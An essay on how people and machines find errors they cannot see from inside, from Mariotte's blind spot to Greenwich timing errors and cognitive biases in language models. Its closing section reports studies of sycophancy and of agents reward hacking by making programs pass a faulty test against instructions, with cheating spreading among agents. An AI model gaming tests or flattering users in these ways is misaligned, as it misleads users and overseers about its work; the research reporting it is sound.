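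The same dilemma applies to Hart's argument. If everything human minds produce is in question, nobody has grounds to say that human brains are flawed. If people may rely on some things, such as counts of patients or the dates when kitchens were finished, they can check their judgements against those things. The check may still be too weak to correct the error, as when Cohen knew about the influence but could not tell from that what to believe instead.

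Evolution may have left people bad at theorising. Fitelson and Sober conclude only that people who accept evolutionary theory should admit that they may be wrong, including about evolution, and use their minds as carefully as they can. In their view, such people cannot answer someone who doubts every observation and rule of inference, but neither can theists, because a theist who trusts human reason on the ground that God designed it has used human reason to reach that belief.

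### The mass of a helium atom

Yudkowsky accepts that people have to examine their minds with their minds, but does not think this should stop them. *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* describes someone in an internet chatroom who expected no nuclear war for 100 years. Asked why he had chosen such a long period, he said it was "pure hope". Yudkowsky argues that a person can see what is wrong with forming beliefs this way and then correct for it. People would be just as hopeful in a world about to have a nuclear war, so their hope is no guide to which world they live in.

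In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), he applies the same approach to the mind as a whole. He asks whether he should trust his brain and answers, "Obviously not; it doesn't always work". He then asks how well it works on which sorts of problem, as he might ask about any other tool. Evolution gives him specific reasons to doubt his brain, which did not evolve to do mathematics, but also a reason to think it could work at all. He weighs these reasons with his brain because he has nothing else to use, and even if he decided to trust a computer program instead, that decision would be his own.

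One objection is that this allows circular reasoning. He expects the future to resemble the past partly because this expectation has worked before. He himself imagines creatures with the opposite habit, who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep a rule that has always failed, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!", which is a good answer by their own standards.

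Yudkowsky replies with the example of a sheet of paper which states both that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. (The real figure is about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ grams.) If believing the paper were a good way to learn about helium, people could discover the masses of atoms without observing anything. But the paper would read the same whatever helium atoms weighed, so there is no plausible account of how it could have come to be right. There is such an account for the brain, because it receives light and sound from its surroundings, and animals whose brains worked as badly as those of the imaginary creatures would soon have died out.

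This explains why people should not believe the paper, but the reasoning is still circular. Yudkowsky knows about light, sound and natural selection only because people trusted their senses and expected the future to resemble the past. His account could not convince one of the imaginary creatures, just as Alston's argument could not convince someone who really doubted their eyes. Yudkowsky accepts this, saying that no argument would convince a rock either. In *My Kind of Reflection*, he admits he has not worked out exactly how his "reflective loops" differ from circular logic. He does not rely on consistency alone, because a map drawn from fantasy will perfectly match four copies of itself.

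The reply is more useful against Hart than against a complete sceptic, because Hart and his readers already accept that some evidence about human error is good. They can use that evidence to ask which ways of forming beliefs respond to the facts. Even when a set of beliefs implies its own reliability, people who hold it can come to reject it by their own standards. Yudkowsky observes that people who lose their religion notice, while they still believe, that their prayers go unanswered or that the story of creation does not make sense to them even on religious assumptions.

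People who can find some flaws in their own reasoning cannot necessarily find them all. A commenter on *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* objected that people may be able to examine only part of their own minds, and may miss some flaws even in that part.

### Dawid's theorem on calibration

Two mathematical results seem to support a more pessimistic view. The first concerns forecasters who are coherent, meaning that their probabilities for every possible sequence of events fit together according to the rules of probability, and that they update them by those rules as events unfold. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns the result of each forecast must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run. In other words, she gives probability 1 to the statement that

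(average forecast) − (proportion of events that happen) → 0

as the number of forecasts grows. The same is true of any endless series of forecasts that she picks out using only what she knows beforehand, such as all those in which she gives a 30% chance of rain.

A forecaster's certainty that her forecasts will prove well calibrated comes from her own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. Suppose she is sure that a coin is fair and that its tosses are unrelated, but it lands heads 70% of the time. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, she still gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss, attributes the results to extraordinary luck, and remains certain that her forecasts will prove well calibrated. Dawid saw this as a problem for the idea that coherence is enough for good reasoning.

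*Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* gives an example of how far two coherent people can disagree after seeing the same evidence. Both see nine balls drawn from an urn, three red and six white. One began by thinking that each draw had the same unknown chance of being red, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and now gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. The other thinks that the urn started with ten balls of each colour and that nobody puts the drawn balls back. Seven of the remaining eleven would then be red, so this person gives the next ball a 7/11 chance.

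Dawid's theorem does not rule out a person finding a particular error. Real people do not have probabilities for every possible sequence of events, and they can abandon an assumption they were once sure of. A forecaster who sees that only 70% of her "90%" events have happened can start saying 70%. Even a perfectly coherent forecaster can correct a mistake if she allowed for it beforehand. If she began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, then after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses she would put the chance of another head at 701/1,002, or about 70%. If she was instead certain that the coin was fair, an observer who was less sure would see her mistake long before the thousandth toss.

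### Löb's theorem on proof

The second result concerns formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Ideally, a system for arithmetic would be able to prove that whatever it proves is true. For any sentence P, it would then be able to prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true". In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that

if a system proves "if P is provable here, then P", it also proves P.

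The system can therefore guarantee its proofs of P only when it can already prove P. If it could do this for every sentence, it could prove every sentence, including false ones.

The case of 0 = 1 shows why. Any reasonable system of arithmetic can prove that 0 does not equal 1. If it could also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable here, then 0 = 1", it could prove that 0 = 1 is not provable. That would prove the system consistent, meaning free of contradictions, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including 0 = 1. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

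Löb's theorem matters in practice to anyone designing a program that reasons about itself. *My Kind of Reflection* explains that Yudkowsky's philosophy came from thinking about an AI that rewrites its own code. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described how the theorem could prevent such an AI from proving that a successor with the same axioms would be trustworthy.

The theorem is much harder to apply to people. Nobody has shown that human beings reason from fixed axioms, and most of what they believe rests on evidence that falls short of proof. The theorem also rules out only a general guarantee. A very simple program can still check a particular proof line by line and find any line that breaks the rules. A stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is sound, although the same question then arises about the stronger system. And if a system contains a contradiction, a long enough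 search will find a proof that 0 = 1, which is enough to show that something is wrong. Similarly, kitchen planners may be unable to prove that their judgement is sound, but ten late kitchens would be good evidence that they allow too little time.

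## How people have found errors they could not see from inside

If a planner has finished ten kitchens late, the completion dates can expose the planner's optimism because they do not depend on how the planner feels about the job. The dates provide an independent check, which is a test whose errors have different causes from those of the judgement it tests. Such checks are harder to find when nobody suspects an error. Scientists nevertheless found a gap in human vision in the 1660s, and in the 1820s they found that careful astronomers could disagree by more than a second about when a star crossed a wire in a telescope.

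### The gap in each eye

While dissecting human and animal bodies, the French physicist Edme Mariotte had often noticed that the optic nerve enters the back of the eye off-centre. In people it enters a little above the middle and nearer the nose. The image of whatever a person looks at directly falls on the middle, so it misses the nerve. Mariotte wanted to know what would happen to an image that fell on the nerve. According to an encyclopedia entry on the website of the Swiss university EPFL, people then expected the spot where the nerve enters to be the most sensitive part of the eye.

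The *Philosophical Transactions* published Mariotte's account in English as *A New Discovery Touching Vision* (1668). Mariotte fixed a small round paper to a dark wall at eye height and another about two feet to its right, slightly lower. He shut his left eye, kept his right eye on the first paper and moved slowly backwards. At about ten feet, the second paper disappeared completely. He could still see objects further to the right, so the paper had not just left his field of view, and the slightest movement of his eye brought it back. His friends repeated the test and got the same result, though at different distances.

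The test also works on a sheet of paper. *Did you see it?*, which presents a program for mapping the blind spot, puts its centre about 16° to the side of where the eye is looking and its width at around 6°. If two marks are 8 cm apart and the right eye looks at the left one, the other should vanish when the sheet is about 28 cm away. At that distance the missing patch is about 3 cm wide. (By the same calculation Mariotte's paper should have vanished at about seven feet, but his figures were approximate and eyes differ.)

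Everyone has this gap in their vision. When Mariotte reported it, the anatomist Jean Pecquet replied that people were amazed nobody had noticed it before. Each eye usually covers the other's gap, and when one eye is shut, the brain fills the open eye's gap with whatever surrounds it, so there is no dark patch to notice.

People even seem to trust the invented part more than what they really see. *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 24 people saw two striped patches and were asked which had unbroken stripes. The other might contain a small square of stripes running the opposite way. Sometimes the middle of one patch fell in the blind spot, where such a square would be invisible. If both patches looked unbroken, the sensible choice was the one in full view, but people preferred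 the one in the blind spot by about 15%. Another group, asked to choose the patch that did contain a square, showed the reverse preference, so people were not simply drawn to the blind-spot side.

*Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports that people have little confidence in their guess about the hidden part of an object when they can see something blocking it. People get no such warning about the blind spot. They also don't make a special effort to check it by moving their eyes, according to *Eye movements do not preferentially test inferences in the blind spot*.

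The blind spot is about as close as vision comes to Hart's idea of a flaw that hides itself, yet Mariotte found it with two pieces of paper. He knew from anatomy where to look. When the second paper disappeared, he knew it was still on the wall because he had put it there and could see it again by moving his eye. He therefore did much of the checking with the flawed eye, using the parts of its retina that worked.

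Mariotte found the blind spot without understanding its cause. He concluded that people see with the membrane behind the retina, because that membrane is missing where the optic nerve enters the eye. Pecquet thought large blood vessels blocked the light. Both men could agree that the paper disappeared, even though neither knew the real reason, which is that the spot has no cells that detect light.

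### The astronomer and his assistant

Astronomers at Greenwich in the 1790s timed stars as they crossed thin vertical wires in a telescope. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes the method. The observer counted the beats of a clock that ticked once a second and noted how far the star was from the wire at the last beat before it crossed and the first beat after. If it was 6 units short at beat 12 and 4 units past at beat 13, it had crossed at 12.6 seconds.

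Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, believed this method was accurate to about a tenth of a second. In January 1796 he dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook, whose times were about 0.8 seconds later than his own. He blamed "a vitious way of observing" and did not expect Kinnebrook to get over it.

Maskelyne took his own timings as the standard, but Mollon and Perkins point out that there is no outside measure of which man was more accurate. Kinnebrook's timings were more erratic, but that does not show that his were the biased ones. The spread in his intervals between wires was typically 0.46 seconds shortly before he left, compared with 0.27 seconds for Maskelyne in 1794.

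Both men had another bias, which is visible in their records. If they had been judging tenths of a second, each final digit from 0 to 9 should have appeared about equally often. Maskelyne favoured 0, 2 and 3, while Kinnebrook usually rounded to the nearest second and almost never wrote a 1. Two centuries later, Mollon and Perkins could detect these habits by counting digits, without knowing when any of the stars had actually crossed.

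The timings may not have been the only reason for the dismissal. That winter Maskelyne had also been pressing Kinnebrook to meet a prospective wife, and Kinnebrook had declined. According to Lund's *‘A Vitious Way of Observing’* (2023), Kinnebrook's letters describe months of argument about the observations. Lund thinks astronomers might have discovered the underlying effect 20 years earlier if Maskelyne had taken Kinnebrook's arguments seriously.

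### Bessel compares himself with others

The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel learned of the dismissal from a history of Greenwich published in 1816. *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007) quotes an 1819 letter in which Bessel accepted that an observer might always be early or late. But he thought observers could overcome the habit, and he had worked hard to develop a method he believed was free of it.

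Bessel later compared his timings with those of other astronomers and found that his differed too. Henrik Walbeck recorded stars an average of 1.04 seconds later than Bessel, with an uncertainty of only a few hundredths of a second. Friedrich Argelander recorded them 1.22 seconds later than Bessel. Wilhelm Struve was 0.22 seconds earlier than Walbeck, so Bessel calculated that Struve must be about 0.80 seconds later than Bessel himself. Bessel published his findings in 1823. He reasoned that Kinnebrook must have wanted to match his employer's times, so his failure to match them showed that the difference was involuntary. Astronomers came to call an observer's constant error the "personal equation".

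Bessel told Struve that nobody could say who was right. He was sure that he was wrong himself, and since the other three disagreed with one another, at least two of them had to be wrong as well. A little algebra shows why he could get no further. Each astronomer's reading is

recorded time = true time + observer's error,

so when two astronomers time the same star, the difference between their readings is

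first observer's error − second observer's error.

Comparing people reveals only the part of their error that they do not share, because the true time cancels out. If all four men had been half a second later, the differences between them would have been the same.

Astronomers could work around the problem without knowing how large anyone's error was. In 1821 Bernhard Nicolai wrote to Bessel that an observer would presumably misjudge every star by the same amount. The intervals between stars would then be right, as long as the same observer recorded the whole series.

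To find out which observers were late, and by how much, astronomers needed a star whose true crossing time they knew. William Christie, a later Astronomer Royal, built an artificial one, which he described in *Description of the Personal Equation Machine of the Royal Observatory, Greenwich* (1887). Clockwork moved a plate in front of the telescope, and small lit holes in the plate looked like stars. As each artificial star reached a wire, two metal studs touched and sent an electrical signal. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Drum chronograph* explains that one pen marked this signal on a rotating drum and another marked when the observer pressed a contact. The gap between the marks was the observer's error.

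Someone still had to adjust the studs by eye so that they touched at the right moment. But they lined up the wire with a stationary star, so they could take their time. Christie also used an eyepiece that reversed the image. If someone tended to set the wire too far to the left, they would err in the opposite direction with the image reversed, and the two errors would cancel. The machine therefore depended on human judgement, but a much easier judgement than the one it tested.

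Extra data does not help if it contains the same error. Peter van de Kamp photographed Barnard's Star for decades from Sproul Observatory and found a wobble that he attributed to planets. As the Society for the History of Astronomy (2025) recounts, other observatories could not confirm it, and other stars on his photographs zigzagged in much the same way. Adjustments to the telescope's lens in 1949 and 1957, together with tiny measuring errors, had produced the wobble. Van de Kamp kept publishing analyses of more photographs, but they could not show whether the wobble was real because they came from the same telescope.

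### Hiding what might mislead the judge

Christie's machine measured an error after the observer had made it. Another approach is to keep the cause of the error from the person judging. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) discusses this as a form of "deliberate ignorance", the choice not to seek available information. For example, some orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen. American courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury while it decides on guilt, although the record matters a great deal in sentencing.

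Hertwig and colleagues say that hiding musicians behind screens during auditions increased the proportion of women in orchestras, citing a 2000 study by Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse. Goldin and Rouse were more careful, warning that some of their estimates were imprecise and that one persistent effect went in the opposite direction. But the case for screens does not depend on that study, because a panel has to know that a violinist is a woman to mark her down for it.

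The panel may still be able to tell what has been hidden from it. Hertwig and colleagues describe a program for identifying patients who needed extra care, which had no information about race but used past healthcare spending as a measure of illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Removing information can also make judgements less accurate. Women are less likely to reoffend than men with similar records, so a risk assessment that ignores sex will tend to overestimate the danger from women and may keep more of them in jail.

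Pronin considers limiting exposure to biasing information the most effective defence against bias, according to Chao's magazine profile *Psychology* (2016). A reader correctly objected that someone would first have to reason well enough to decide which information is biasing, but that person doesn't need to be free of the bias. An orchestra manager who suspects that musicians' looks affect the audition panel can put up a screen even if looks affect the manager too.

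A double-blind drug trial can guard against biases that its organisers haven't identified. Neither the patients nor the doctors know who is taking the drug, so their hopes for it cannot favour one group over the other. But blinding does not correct an error that affects both groups equally, such as one caused by a faulty blood pressure monitor.

### Four cards and a group

People can also find errors by arguing. In the 1960s, Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards that show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

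The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people choose the A and the 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers.

The groups in Moshman and Geil's study had five or six members. If each member had the same 9% chance of solving the puzzle as the students who worked alone, the chance that a group of five would contain at least one solver is

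1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%,

and for a group of six it is 43%. Even if every solver had persuaded the rest, fewer than half the groups should have succeeded, but 70% of those that discussed the puzzle from the start did. Some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone, which *Reasoning as a social competence* also reports. One student might see why the 4 is useless and another might ask what would happen if the 7 had a vowel on the back.

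Later studies found smaller but still large gains, with 50% of groups succeeding in one and 63% in another. The members of these groups had the same kind of brain and often made the same mistake at first. They could correct it because the reason the 7 matters is easy to follow once somebody mentions it. Discussion will not help if nobody can think of the objection or everyone finds it unconvincing.

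### What extra reviewers cannot catch

Suppose reviewers look for flaws in a plan. Each catches 80% of the flaws, and whether one reviewer misses a flaw has no bearing on whether another does. Three reviewers will all miss a particular flaw with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8%. Now suppose that 5% of the flaws are invisible to every human being, and that the 80% applies only to the rest. The share that three reviewers miss is

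0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576,

or about 5.8%. Adding reviewers soon stops making much difference:

| Reviewers | Flaws missed if all are visible | Flaws missed if 5% are invisible |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.03% |

No number of reviewers can get below 5%. Condorcet's theorem about majority votes fails for the same reason when something misleads all the voters.

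Reviewers can do much worse than the middle column even if no flaw is completely invisible. Suppose half the flaws are so obvious that everyone catches them, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each of the others. On average a reviewer still catches 80%. But three reviewers will miss

0.5 × 0.4³ = 3.2%

of the flaws, four times as many as before, because they tend to miss the same ones.

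Software engineers have tested whether people working independently make different mistakes. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) explains a method dating from 1978, in which several programmers write the same program independently and the computer uses the majority result. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are unrelated, at least two should fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million. If there is also one input in 10,000 that all three programmers get wrong, the majority will fail more than 30 times as often.

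In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program have unrelated failures. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, they had 27 programmers write versions of the same program and ran a million tests on each. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption for that program. The programmers had worked separately, but some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Extra versions may still help, though by less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

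It is also hard to prove that rare failures are unrelated. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming this for systems that must almost never fail. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, engineers would have to run a single system for more than 100,000 years to expect to see one.

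### When a flaw would stay hidden

No human method could detect a flaw if everyone shared it, no instrument or outcome ever contradicted it, and it distorted every check in the same way as the original judgement. The blind spot meets only the first condition, because everyone has it but a paper on a wall is enough to contradict it. The personal equation does not meet even the first. Astronomers found it because their errors differed. If they had all been late by the same amount, they might not have suspected anything until someone built a machine like Christie's.

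Cognitive closure may look like a flaw that meets all three conditions. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a kind of mind closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. He argues that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain.

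But McGinn points out that closure need not be hidden, because a mind can recognise a problem it cannot solve. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only of what it has perceived. It could never understand atoms, so the physical world would always puzzle it, but it would know that it was puzzled. People with a bias usually feel no such puzzlement, and the shoppers who chose the right-most stockings felt none.

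Being puzzled by a problem is also weak evidence of cognitive closure, meaning that the human mind could never solve it. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that people might discover and state the true theory of consciousness without grasping it intuitively, much as mathematicians can describe a four-dimensional cube they cannot picture. A computer can also check every line of a proof that is too long for anyone to follow.

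Vlerick and Boudry also describe a case closer to a hidden flaw, in which people cannot reach the true theory but find a false one perfectly clear. McGinn thinks this has happened to philosophers who believe they have explained consciousness. He and others reject those theories, so the mistake is not hidden from everyone. It would be much harder to detect if everyone found the same false theory satisfying and none of its predictions failed.

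Ethics may be more vulnerable to shared errors, because no instrument measures moral truths, if there are any. People usually test a moral principle by asking whether its consequences seem right. Suppose everyone gave too little weight to the suffering of animals that do not look like us. A principle that ignored these animals would seem to pass the test, because people would be judging it by intuitions with the same bias.

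People can still find some moral errors by looking for inconsistencies. Someone who supports a programme when told it will save 200 of 600 people, but rejects it when told 400 will die, can see that the wording has influenced them. Disagreement also helps, as it helped Bessel. Many slaveholders thought slavery was acceptable, but the people they enslaved did not, so not everyone shared the error. Errors are harder to find when their victims cannot speak or have not yet been born.

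Events will eventually contradict a wrong prediction about the year 2500, but too late to help whoever made it. Forecasters can test themselves on predictions for next year, but good calibration there may not carry over to the next five centuries, just as weather forecasters who are well calibrated about the weather can be overconfident about general knowledge. Forecasters also disagree with one another about the far future, which shows that some of them are wrong but doesn't reveal the direction of any bias they share.

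### Why a list of known flaws cannot show how many remain

Sometimes people can estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose two reviewers work separately on a long report. Each finds 40 mistakes, and 32 of these are the same. The second reviewer caught 32 of the 40 mistakes that the first one found, or 80%. If the second reviewer catches 80% of all the mistakes, the total is

40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

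Together the reviewers have found 48 of an estimated 50 errors, so about 2 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

The method works only if the mistakes one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. An ecologist whose nets let small fish escape will get a good estimate of the number of large fish but learn nothing about the small ones. Similarly, if the report also contained a thousand mistakes that no human reviewer could see, each reviewer would still find 40, with 32 in common, and the estimate would still be 50.

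If psychologists keep rediscovering the same biases, they may have found most of the ones their methods can detect. To find others, they need a different kind of check, and even that will reveal only the errors it can detect. An astronomer in 1790 could have listed every known fault of the Greenwich telescope and its clock without suspecting that the observer's own timing was also a source of error.

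## Whether AI escapes human flaws or inherits them

A machine could check human reasoning in the different way that people need, provided its errors had different causes from theirs. Hart believes AI can meet this condition unless people force it to converge with human thinking, and *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species* calls the arrival of an intelligence without the human flaw "inevitable".

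Hart is right that an AI could avoid human flaws. There is no reason to expect a chess program that learns only by playing against itself to share a human player's bad habits. But most of the AI systems that people now ask for advice are language models, which learn largely from people and so can pick up human errors without having evolved them.

### Two ways to inherit a bias

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of which people wrote. It does well by predicting what a writer would put next, whether or not the writer was right. If most people who describe a plane crash go on to say that flying is dangerous, the model will learn to do the same.

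Human text also contains corrections, so a model can learn an error along with the explanation of why it is one. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) had ChatGPT-4o assign each word in a list to either Sara or John. It gave "home" and "family" to Sara and "salary" and "office" to John. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. That reply is more specific than the doubt people feel about the bat-and-ball problem. But Hills asked the question only after answers he knew to be flawed. If the model found fault with sound answers just as readily, its replies would not help anyone tell sound answers from flawed ones.

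Developers then train the model on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people pick, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the usual assumption about how people choose. If two answers deserve scores of A and B, the chance that someone prefers the first is

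1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − B))),

where β measures how consistently people pick the better answer. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost never pick the worse one.

This formula allows for random error but not for bias. Suppose three quarters of raters prefer the answer that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. With β set at 1, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the wrong answer about 1.1 points above the right one, since e^1.1 is about 3. Asking more raters would make that figure more precise but would not correct the bias.

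Horter and colleagues reduced the problem by having another language model estimate how likely each human choice was to reflect a bias, then lowering β for the suspect choices. Roughly, three biased choices weighted at 0.1 each count for less than one sound choice weighted at 0.9. Models trained this way picked the unbiased answer more often, even when most of the raters' choices were biased. However, the researchers first had to correct the judging model with 20 labelled examples of each bias, so someone already had to know the right answers, and the method could not remove a bias that nobody had identified.

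Training for approval can also produce sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to side with its user whether or not the user is right. Someone who believes a falsehood may prefer an answer that agrees with it, and if enough raters do this, agreement will score higher than accuracy. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the problem can sustain itself. The model confirms what its user already believes, so the user never sees the evidence that might have changed their mind.

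Hart is therefore right that fitting an AI to human preferences can introduce human errors. But "reintroduces" wrongly implies that a language model is free of such errors before people rate its answers. By then it has already learned from human text, so leaving out the ratings would not produce a mind free of human flaws.

### How biased the models are

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 language models for eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios, varied the details and wording, and collected more than 2.8 million responses. One example is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. The first is better, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, but the second sounds more reassuring.

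The average share of a model's answers that matched the human bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5. Larger models generally did better, although the improvement levelled off. The results also varied greatly between biases. GPT-4.1 showed confirmation bias in fewer than 1% of its answers, but in 47% of the relevant cases its answers based probability on how typical something seemed.

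Knipper and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so these figures do not show whether the models were more biased than humans. A model that answered at random would also pick the biased option some of the time. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and models in use by late 2026 may do better.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people. According to an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they used GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and their first study compared the models' responses to 22 moral dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models had a stronger preference than the participants for doing nothing. A second study, with 490 people, found the same pattern and a further bias that people did not share. Every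 model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their advice could change depending on whether someone asked "Should I go?" or "Should I cancel?" However, Cheung and colleagues found the models more altruistic than people when personal interest conflicted with the interests of others.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that training on human approval often hides a bias without removing it. Their best example is a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. When asked directly, language models described African Americans in positive terms. But when the researchers presented the same content in African American English instead of Standard American English, several models became more likely to give the speaker a lower-status job, to convict them of a crime and to sentence them to death. On this view, the training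 changes what a model says about a group but not the associations that affect its decisions, so asking a model whether it is prejudiced would reveal about as little as asking a person.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also report that many biases have grown stronger in newer models. This claim and the finding that larger models did better mostly concern different kinds of error, so they conflict less than they seem to. Knipper and colleagues' scenarios often have an answer that can be worked out, while much of the evidence for growing bias comes from judgements about groups of people. Training may correct errors more easily when there is an answer to work out.

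Some of the evidence that models exaggerate human biases is also open to question. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o judged people's competence from their faces, and its bias appeared larger than that of human participants. But GPT-4o was instructed to rely on its instincts when unsure, which may have increased the bias.

Some biases in language models do not come from people. Marin-Llobet and colleagues mention that models prefer text written by language models to text written by humans, a preference they are unlikely to have learned from their training data. Such a bias is less worrying than an inherited one for someone who wants a check on human judgement, because people do not share it and so are more likely to notice it.

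### Models that follow the group

The flaw that most concerns Hart is the habit of letting the group decide what is true, and language models have a version of it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups in which every member was a copy of the same model. One copy at a time saw which of two opinions each of the others held, and then chose its own. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always fitted the formula

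½ × [1 + tanh(c(m + h))].

Here m is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second, h is the model's own leaning, and c is the strength of its conformity. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose c is 2 and h is 0.1. When the others are evenly divided, a copy of the model chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. When 90% of them hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only 6% of the time. A large group that started with that 90% majority would keep it, and more than 95% of its members would end up holding the second opinion even though each of them leans towards the first.

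Groups of copies of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's models, could get stuck like this on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. On other pairs, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the group returned to the model's own preference regardless of how it started. Many of the questions were political, and the copies gave one another no reasons, so the result resembles the Swiss students' answers about trade unions more than the answers about lines on a card in Asch's experiment.

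In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used a task with a clear rule and included models that were current in late 2026. The six main models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and five from OpenAI, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Each worked as an agent, meaning it could use tools. It had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail. An agent could cheat, for example by making the program return the wrong answer for that input. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

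When agents running GPT-5.6-luna, the version Vaid used most, worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped agents from copying them. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still copied it.

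Vaid suggests that models acquire conformity from human text and from training on human approval, but recognises that much of the agents' cheating may come from seeing a method that works and signs that it is allowed. The agents cheated in 84 out of 84 cases when the record attributed the cheat to a teammate, and in 72 out of 84 when it presented the cheat as their own earlier attempt. One sentence saying that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 out of 68 lone agents to cheat.

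Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. This suggests that language models, though they learn from human text, need not end up copying one another's violations. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training, which aims to make a model follow people's goals and rules, may partly explain the result. If so, the kind of training that Hart expects to restore human flaws may have helped to remove one. But the evidence covers only one Anthropic model and one kind of task, and Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

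### A copy that has not seen the facts

People, like the participants who had heard about the flood, find it hard to set aside what they know. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4.1 and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could do better. They used 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in which "yes" was the favourable answer. Each decision came in eight versions, describing a man or a woman of one of four races. A ninth version left out race and gender, so the model's answer to it was blind to both.

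They measured the answers in logits, a scale based on odds. Each answer's score was

ln(probability of "yes" / probability of "no").

A score of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. With no special instructions, GPT-4.1's scores differed from its blind scores by an average of 3.85 points in either direction. A gap that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. If the model was evenly split when blind, it would now say "yes" about 98% or 2% of the time, depending on the direction.

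Christian and Mazor then tried several ways of getting the models to disregard race and gender. The average gaps were:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a version without them, shown later in the conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

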